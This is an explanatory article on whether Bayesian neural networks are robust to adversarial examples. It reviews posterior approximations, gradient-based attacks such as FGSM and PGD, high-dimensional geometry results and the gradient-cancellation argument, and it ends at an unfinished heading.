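# Robustness of Bayesian neural networks to high-dimensional inputs and other undesirable data properties

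## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what is it said to resist?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed set of weights. It predicts by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights drawn from that distribution. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s, and its main attraction has been that it measures how uncertain a prediction is. Since about 2017, some researchers have claimed that such networks also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A survey published in 2023 turned this claim into practical advice for people whose data have many dimensions or other "undesired" properties. The claim is hard to judge partly because nobody can compute the exact Bayesian average for a network of useful size, so the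 evidence always concerns some approximation.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several classes. In a neural network, this function depends on many adjustable numbers, the weights $w$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, summed over the training examples. This produces a standard network, which has one fixed setting of $w$.

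The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight settings chosen before anyone looks at the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

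Weight settings that fit the data well, and that the prior did not rule out, have high posterior density. To predict the label $y$ of a new input, one averages over all of them, or in practice over $M$ draws $w_1, \dots, w_M$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

The averaged prediction is about as confident as the individual draws if they agree on an input, and spreads its probability over several classes if they disagree. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and shrinks as data accumulate. Individual draws can still be very confident. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found test images for which successive draws swung between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability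 near 0, while their average was moderate.

### How people approximate the posterior

The integral has one dimension for each network weight, often millions in total, and the posterior has many separate peaks, or modes. Five methods recur in the literature on robustness.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weight setting as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and follows its motion over the surface defined by the posterior density. The place where it stops is a candidate for the next draw. If the run is long enough, the draws come from the true posterior. This takes so much computation that Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass through the training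 data) and got 720 usable draws from three separate runs, or chains. The chains gave similar predictions, though some individual weights still differed between them, and no test can prove that a sampler has found the whole posterior.

Variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior by optimisation. It uses a simple family of distributions, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and widths until the result is as close as possible to the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this doubles the number of trainable parameters. The fitted distribution also usually sits around a single mode, so it understates epistemic uncertainty. Training takes a reasonable amount of time. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), which compared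 models of the forces between atoms, two variational networks took 0.9 and 1.2 hours to train on the larger dataset, against 1.3 hours for an ensemble of five standard networks. Prediction took more than twenty times as long as with the ensemble, because each prediction required 20 weight draws.

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, was introduced to reduce overfitting. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time and average several passes, and showed that this amounts to a rough form of variational inference. The extra passes are the only added computation. Like ordinary VI, it stays near one mode, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as prone to underestimating uncertainty far from the training data.

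The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution keeps only the highest point of the posterior distribution over the weights. Maximising $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$ is the same as minimising the usual loss plus a penalty on the weights. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the penalty is $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$, known as weight decay. The MAP solution is in effect a standard network trained with this kind of penalty. It takes one training run and represents no uncertainty about the weights.

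A deep ensemble trains several standard networks, commonly five, from different random starts and averages their predictions. An ensemble of five takes five times the compute of one network. The members tend to settle in different modes, which a single fitted Gaussian cannot represent. However, Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider the deep ensemble a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

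Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC draws as a reference to measure how close methods that need less computation come to HMC. In the table below, agreement is the share of CIFAR-10 test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities, from 0 to 1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which gives an idea of the best score to expect.

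| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One standard network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The deep ensemble, which many people do not regard as Bayesian, came closer to the reference than variational inference did. Izmailov and colleagues caution against judging true Bayesian networks by the performance of variational ones. Their caution matters for robustness because much of the published evidence comes from variational inference and dropout.

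Sampling takes less computation than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for its wider use, estimate that for networks with millions of weights, modern samplers need roughly as much computation as the training run that precedes them. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that sampling multiplied the running time per ensemble member by 8 to 12 on two small datasets. On one of them, though, a single sampled member put more probability on the correct answers than an ensemble of 8,000 standard networks. In the measurements of *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the computation needed for sampling rose considerably faster with the number of weights than that needed for variational inference. Sommer and Rügamer also estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times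 as much computation as with one standard network, because every stored draw has to process every new input.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

Take an input $x$ that a classifier $\hat{y}$ gets right, its label $y$, and an attack radius $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for a change $\eta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(\hat{y}(x + \eta),\, y\big)$$

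If the classifier gets $x + \eta$ wrong, then $x + \eta$ is an adversarial example. The size of $\eta$ here is its $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single feature. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the full range. Some experiments use Euclidean distance, $L_2$, instead, and radii in the two measures are not comparable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest widely used attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

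$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\hat{y}(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ contains one number per pixel, and its sign indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel at once by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

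Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same idea in many smaller steps, usually 10, 20 or 40. After each step, the attacker clips the input back if it is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, and recomputes the gradient. According to Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) in *Attacking Bayes*, either attack should target the loss of the averaged prediction when used against a Bayesian neural network.

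Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and radius. It means little unless both are reported. It can only overestimate robustness, because an attack may fail even when an adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy under FGSM, for instance, is an upper bound on robust accuracy under a stronger attack.

### Three meanings of "robust"

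Some of the confusion over Bayesian neural networks comes from the word "robustness". Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, the survey behind the practical advice, reserve it for giving correct answers under attack, which robust accuracy measures. Others use it for detecting an attack, for instance by rejecting any input on which the posterior draws disagree. Xiong and colleagues consider detection a weaker property, which is reasonable, since a car that flags a doctored stop sign as suspicious still hasn't identified it as a stop sign. Others call a model robust if it stays accurate when the data change for ordinary reasons, such as fog or a different camera.

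Robustness in one of these senses is weak evidence of robustness in the others. For example, the HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues were slightly better than deep ensembles at flagging images from a different dataset, but clearly worse at classifying corrupted versions of familiar images.

### Where the claim comes from

Xiong and colleagues reviewed research on which properties of training data make a model easier to attack. In May 2023 they searched leading conferences and journals, screened 4,359 papers and kept 77. They sorted these by eight kinds of property: number of samples, dimensionality, type of distribution, density, separation, concentration, label quality, and domain-specific properties, which in practice meant properties of images. Most of the papers agree on the direction of each effect. The harmful conditions include the following.

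- Many dimensions: each input consists of a large number of features, such as pixels.
- Few samples: the training set is too small, and a robust model needs more examples than a merely accurate one.
- Class imbalance: some classes have far fewer training examples than others.
- Low density: examples of the same class lie far apart, so the model has little to go on in between.
- Poor separation: examples of different classes lie close together, and a small change can carry an input from one class to another.
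- High concentration: any set of misclassified inputs, however placed, grows to cover a large share of the data once one adds every point within the attack radius.
- Label noise: some training examples carry the wrong label.

Under practical implications, Xiong and colleagues recommend probabilistic models such as Bayesian neural networks as more robust given "'undesired' data properties, such as high dimensionality". This general advice is extrapolated from dimensionality alone and relies on one paper. Both citations for the recommendation point to *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) by Ginevra Carbone and colleagues, which argues that averaging over the posterior can cancel the gradients an attacker needs when the data occupy fewer dimensions than the input space has. Xiong and colleagues discuss that paper only under dimensionality. In the same passage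 of advice, they recommend scale-invariant classifiers for class imbalance, and they list choosing models by other data properties, such as separation and density, as an open problem that could be valuable to work on.

The claim that Bayesian networks resist attacks was already circulating by then. Feng and colleagues trace it through papers from 2017 onwards that reported either successful detection of adversarial examples or better accuracy under attack, and then through later work that took this "inherent" robustness as a known fact and built on it. The claim is plausible, since an altered input might well make the posterior draws disagree. As early as 2014, though, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that neither dropout nor averaging several models made networks significantly less vulnerable. Matthew Wicker, a co-author of the 2020 paper, argued in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural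 Networks* (2021) that Bayesian learning can produce more robust predictors in theory and had done so in particular instances, but that such anecdotal evidence is not enough for safety-critical uses. After the survey, Feng and colleagues checked the code behind several of the favourable results and found implementation errors. Once they had corrected the errors, they found no evidence of inherent robustness.

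## Why are networks with many inputs easier to fool?

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a change $\eta$ in the input $x$ shifts the output by $w^\top \eta$. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best to raise every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lower every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. All the terms then have the same sign, and the shift is

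$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With weights of average size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. That is enough to reverse a fairly confident prediction: if the model uses the logistic function to turn its output into a probability, an output of 2 means 88%, and after the attack it means 13%.

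Random changes of the same size do far less. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and their expected sum is zero. With weights all of size $m$, each term has variance $(\epsilon m)^2$. These variances add, so the sum has variance $d(\epsilon m)^2$ and a typical size of $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$, here about 0.14. The attacker's effect on the sum is therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times that of a typical random change, which is 28 times for a digit and 388 times for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. So training with random noise does little to protect a network from attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training digits, FGSM still fooled the network 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

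This calculation keeps the average weight fixed as $d$ grows. In practice, people usually start training with weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that the output does not grow with the number of inputs. The attacker's shift then grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and the random shift stays near $\epsilon$, so their ratio still grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

The argument is exact for a linear classifier. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$. The argument is only approximate for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually fall in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

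### Theorems about every classifier

Other explanations rely on geometry rather than on properties of the network. In a sphere or cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers a fair share of the shape. This is called concentration of measure.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors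 in networks trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions.

By their theorem, if a model correctly classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million.

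This result holds only for models that make some errors, so Xiong and colleagues overstate it when they list it among proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in many dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with quadratic units, which suit the problem. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples.

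Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that covers perfect classifiers too. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that images are points in a $d$-dimensional cube, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$. The remainder fills at least half. If one adds every point within distance $\epsilon$ of the remainder, the enlarged region covers almost the whole cube, and only a tiny volume of class $c$ is safe from attack. The images of the class cannot all crowd into that volume if their probability density never exceeds some bound $U_c$. A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

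$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, then $U_c = 2$ and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of the points. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it still matters because a change of length 1 spread over more pixels alters each of them less, by 0.036 for a digit and 0.0026 for the photograph. The formula is much weaker for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, which most tests of Bayesian networks use. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the guaranteed probability is below zero, so the theorem gives no information. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version that helps when a class takes up only a small fraction of the cube.

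Robust learning can also need more data when inputs have many dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), whose result Xiong and colleagues summarise, considered two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud. A fixed number of examples is enough to learn an accurate classifier in any number of dimensions $d$, but the number needed for an equally good robust classifier grows as $\sqrt{d}$. This gap remains for non-linear classifiers, but disappears for them if the features are close to binary. Consistent with this, MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, needed fewer examples than CIFAR-10 in experiments.

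All three results apply equally to Bayesian and standard neural networks, provided the data meet the assumptions. A Bayesian network averages many predictions but still assigns each input one label, and the proofs do not depend on how a classifier chooses its labels.

### Theorems about random networks

Two related results are narrower. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) studied networks at initialisation, with random weights scaled in the usual way. Each component of the input gradient is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so an attacker who changes all $d$ inputs by up to $\epsilon$ can produce a total effect of about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, as in the linear model with scaled-down weights. Xiong and colleagues report that attacks on such networks succeed more often as $d$ grows, whatever the pattern of connections, and that penalising the size of the gradient during training weakens this dependence.

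De Palma and colleagues proved that the change needed to fool a network with random, untrained weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows, whatever the architecture. Xiong and colleagues present this as a fact about classifiers in general, which the theorem does not show. Networks drawn from a suitably scaled Gaussian prior have random, untrained weights, so both results describe individual members of a Bayesian neural network before it has seen any data. They do not cover trained networks or an average over many draws.

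### The number of inputs and the dimension of the data

Very few of the possible settings of 784 pixels look like a digit. Real digits vary in a few ways, such as slant, thickness and the shape of a loop, so they occupy a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all images. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it. A sheet of paper rolled up in a room has intrinsic dimension two, although its points have three coordinates. The ambient dimension is the number of inputs, and the difference between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold.

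In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of several datasets with three methods.

| Data | Number of inputs | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
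| The same, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension differ by a factor of about three between methods, but all are far below the number of inputs. The large photographs have 25 times as many inputs as the small ones but nearly the same intrinsic dimension, so almost all the added directions lead off the manifold.

Intrinsic dimension matters for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. Data on a thin surface have such a high density there that $U_c$ becomes too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. In their work on the sphere, Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the data manifold itself, so a method that protects only against changes pointing off the manifold would leave those errors in place.

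### Directions that training leaves alone

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weight on that pixel has no effect on the training loss, so its gradient is always zero and ordinary training leaves the weight at its random initial value. An attacker who brightens the pixel therefore changes the output.

The same happens in any direction in which the training inputs have no component. Each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, so do all the changes, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value.

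Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) made this precise in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They considered a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, of which only the first-layer weights are trained. Let $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions be off the data subspace, and let $k$ of the hidden units be active for an input in the subspace. The off-manifold gradient, meaning the part of the input gradient at right angles to the data, then has a length of at least

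$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random initial weights. For data in a 32-dimensional subspace of the 784 pixels, with half the units active, this comes to 0.49. Only the fraction $\ell/d$ matters, and it cannot exceed 1, so adding more unused dimensions hardly raises the bound. The input itself grows, however. If its coordinates keep a typical size of 1, its length is about $\sqrt{d}$, and a change of fixed length becomes small beside it.

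A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, since the slope may reverse farther from the input. A second theorem therefore constructs an adversarial perturbation. Its direction is the same for every input in the subspace, and its length is at most a constant times the network's output, if a fixed share of the dimensions lies off the subspace and a fixed share of the relevant units is active. The proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, or about 3,700 unused dimensions for ten hidden units, which Melamed and colleagues regard as a limitation of their technique. Treating the data as lying in a flat subspace is also a simplification. MNIST needs 86 flat dimensions to capture 90% of its variance, several times most estimates of its intrinsic dimension, because the real manifold is curved.

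If leftover initial weights are the problem, two simple remedies are smaller initial weights and weight decay. The off-manifold gradient is proportional to the initial size of the weights. If their variance is of the order of $1/d^2$ instead of $1/d$, the gradient shrinks to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and an attacker would need a change about as large as the input itself. Weight decay works because the data don't affect the unused part of the weights, so each training step multiplies that part by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is now the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, it falls to less than 1% of its initial size after 50,000 steps.

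Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller initial weights on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace then needed larger changes to the input, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. The MAP solution, which includes weight decay, also shrinks the weights in unused directions towards zero. A full posterior keeps the prior's spread in those directions, and the Bayesian argument relies on averaging to cancel those weights' contributions.

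Haldar and colleagues dispute that leftover weights are the main cause. They point out that, for data exactly in a subspace, the trained part of the weights keeps growing if training continues until convergence, so the leftover part eventually stops affecting the classification. In their own model, the data form clusters, each displaced off the manifold by a small random offset, and the network learns to use these offsets as if they were signal. In the limit of long training, the off-manifold change needed to fool a two-layer network shrinks towards zero as the dimension gap grows when measured by the largest change to any single input, but its Euclidean length levels off. In their simulations, smaller initial weights or a weight penalty helped only slightly.

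The two accounts are compatible, since practical training stops after a finite time and real data are not exactly flat. The difference matters for Bayesian networks because averaging over draws of the weights may cancel random leftovers, which differ between draws, but will not cancel a dependence that all the draws have learned from the data.

### Is dimension itself the cause?

Haldar and colleagues also tested whether unused inputs are harmful in practice. They surrounded MNIST digits with a grey border, which adds inputs but no information. A border three pixels wide increases the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156. As they widened the border, smaller changes were enough to fool a convolutional network. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, and PGD succeeded more often at a given radius when the resolution was higher.

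These experiments make a purely geometric explanation less likely. A classifier that ignored the grey border would be exactly as robust as before, so a robust solution still exists, but training fails to find it. Similarly, if images are enlarged by copying each pixel into a square block, a classifier could average each block and classify the result as it did the small image. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, no block average does either, so the enlargement would not help an attacker against this classifier.

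Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST in this way until it had as many inputs as CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the enlarged digits were still more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the distribution of the data, not its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. In their view, simple images with plain backgrounds are easier to defend because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which makes the classes more concentrated. Dimension therefore cannot explain the difference between those two datasets, but the padding experiment suggests that adding inputs to a given dataset can still do harm.

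The effect of the number of inputs, $d$, also depends on how far apart the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows this for linear classifiers. When the classes are just far enough apart for a robust boundary to exist, the robust error of any learning method after $n$ examples is at least of the order of $d/n$ for some data, although ordinary error can fall as $1/n$. When the classes are farther apart than the attack radius requires by a fixed margin, there is a method whose robust error also falls as $1/n$ and does not depend on $d$ if the overall spread of the data is fixed.

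Networks trained on real data also seem to have room to become more robust. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Any limit that follows from the error rate alone must therefore be much looser for MNIST than for the spheres.

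*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct study of resolution. It used high-resolution photographs shrunk to a series of smaller sizes, so that the number of inputs changed but the subject did not. Across a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness, attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose.

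Yet the same images violated the assumptions of the inevitability theorems. Each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the image space as the resolution rose, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. Pal and colleagues had shown that some such concentration is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, and that it is sufficient if the concentrated classes are also far enough apart. Higher resolution thus moves the data towards conditions in which robustness is possible, even though trained networks become easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is mainly due to the interplay of geometry and data or to the architecture of the networks.

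In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class. They adjusted images of random noise until the network was more than 90% confident that they belonged to a given CIFAR-10 class, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For a standard network with a robust accuracy of 0%, they spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce this dimension. The correlation fits the idea that standard networks leave most directions unconstrained, but the measurement is partly circular. When a network is easy to fool, the noise needs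 only slight adjustment, so the resulting images remain almost as varied as the noise.

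## Why might averaging over a posterior cancel an attack?

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) turned the idea that averaging cancels leftover random weights into a theorem. They argued that for very large networks with unlimited data, the average gradient that an attacker would follow is exactly zero, even if every network drawn from the posterior has a large gradient. Their proof had a gap, which the same six researchers closed for data on a flat surface in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). The repaired theorem describes the gradient at a point on the data manifold, but an attacker moves some distance away from that point.

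### A model with two weights

Suppose every training input is a point $(t, 0)$ with target $t$. The model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and each weight has a standard normal prior. Since $x_2$ is always zero in training, $w_2$ doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. With enough precise data, $w_1$ is very close to 1 in nearly every posterior draw.

The slope off the axis is $w_2$, which might be 0.8 in one draw and −1.3 in the next. Its mean is 0. At the point $(1, 0.5)$, a draw predicts $1 + 0.5\,w_2$. The averaged prediction there is still 1, the same as on the axis, and the draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A standard network resembles one draw, with $w_2$ still at its random starting value. (The MAP solution also has $w_2 = 0$, so this model doesn't strictly need averaging.)

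Averaging does not cancel attacks along the axis. Moving the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, 0)$ changes the averaged prediction by 0.5, because every draw has learned that slope from the data. This example is a Bayesian linear regression. For such models, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior with one built from the worst-case loss under attack, and reports that the second was consistently more robust. Robustness can therefore be improved even in the simplest case with an exact posterior.

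### The argument of 2020

Carbone and colleagues start from earlier theorems showing that gradient descent reaches zero loss everywhere on the data manifold as the number of hidden units and the number of examples both go to infinity. All the networks in the posterior then agree on the manifold and can differ only away from it. Because the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient has no component in that direction, and any gradient that remains must point off the manifold. Carbone and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network is open to gradient attacks only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space.

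They then show that every such network has a counterpart with the opposite off-manifold gradient at a given point. If a network $f$ has off-manifold gradient $v$ at a point $x$, we can add a smooth function $g$ that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around $x$, but has off-manifold gradient $-2v$ at $x$. The sum $f + g$ fits the data exactly as well as $f$, and its off-manifold gradient at $x$ is $-v$. A network of unlimited size can represent any smooth function, so some setting of the weights produces $f + g$. In the two-weight model, the counterpart of $w_2 = 0.8$ is $w_2 = -0.8$.

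Carbone and colleagues assume an uninformative prior, which gives every weight setting the same density. Two networks that agree on the manifold have the same likelihood, so they have the same posterior density. The gradients of each pair therefore cancel, and the average gradient over the posterior is zero.

### Why an opposite network is not enough

The average off-manifold slope can be nonzero even if every weight setting has an opposite with the same fit and density. Suppose a posterior has three equally likely weight settings, two with a slope of 1 and one with a slope of −1. Each has such an opposite, but the average slope is 1/3. Opposite slopes cancel only if the settings with slope $v$ have the same total probability as those with slope $-v$. Equal density does not guarantee this, because a large volume of weight space may produce one function and a small volume its opposite.

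In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), a reviewer objected that nobody had shown the off-manifold gradient to be zero in expectation. In the journal version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) accept this and call the earlier conclusion a conjecture. They also warn that not every distribution of weights will produce the cancellation when averaged over.

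Another reviewer's comment exposes a different problem, which is that the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the output behave differently. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f.$$

For squared error, $\mathcal{L} = (f - y)^2$, the first factor is $2(f - y)$, which is zero whenever the fit is perfect. The loss gradient is then zero in every direction, for both standard and Bayesian networks. A zero loss gradient does not by itself protect a network from attack. In the two-weight model, a single draw with $w_2 = 5$ has zero loss and zero loss gradient at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 0.1)$ it predicts 1.5 instead of 1. The usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it, and its gradient shrinks along with it.

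So a vanishing average gradient of the output could distinguish Bayesian networks from others, but a vanishing loss gradient at a perfect fit does not. The later theorem is about the average output gradient.

### The repair with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The values of a function drawn from it, at any finite list of inputs, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel $K(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. For example, if the kernel is large for nearby inputs, the functions vary smoothly.

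Radford Neal connected Gaussian processes to neural networks. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of a suitable scale, these contributions are independent random variables, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows. An infinitely wide Bayesian neural network is therefore a Gaussian process, and similar results hold for deeper networks.

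This helps because a Gaussian process has a posterior that one can write down. Given training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, targets $y$ and Gaussian observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad a = \big(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y,$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The coefficients $a_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. To find the slope of $m$ at $x$, it is enough to differentiate the kernel.

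Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the data manifold, and suppose the kernel depends only on the dot product of its inputs, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$. The slope in direction $v$ is

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i).$$

If the manifold is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin, then $v$ is at right angles to every point on it, including every training input. Each $v \cdot x_i$ is therefore zero, so the whole sum is zero whatever the targets are.

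The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$. This adds a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, which vanishes if $x$ lies on the manifold. Kernels based on squared distance contribute $v \cdot (x - x_i)$, which is also zero. The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues also lists kernels built from other powers of the coordinate differences, but the same step fails in general for those kernels. For classification, the mean of the network's score before it is converted to a probability has the same form with different coefficients, so the result also holds.

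Unlike the 2020 argument, this proof holds for any amount of data and does not need a perfect fit, but it assumes that the manifold is flat.

### How much each assumption matters

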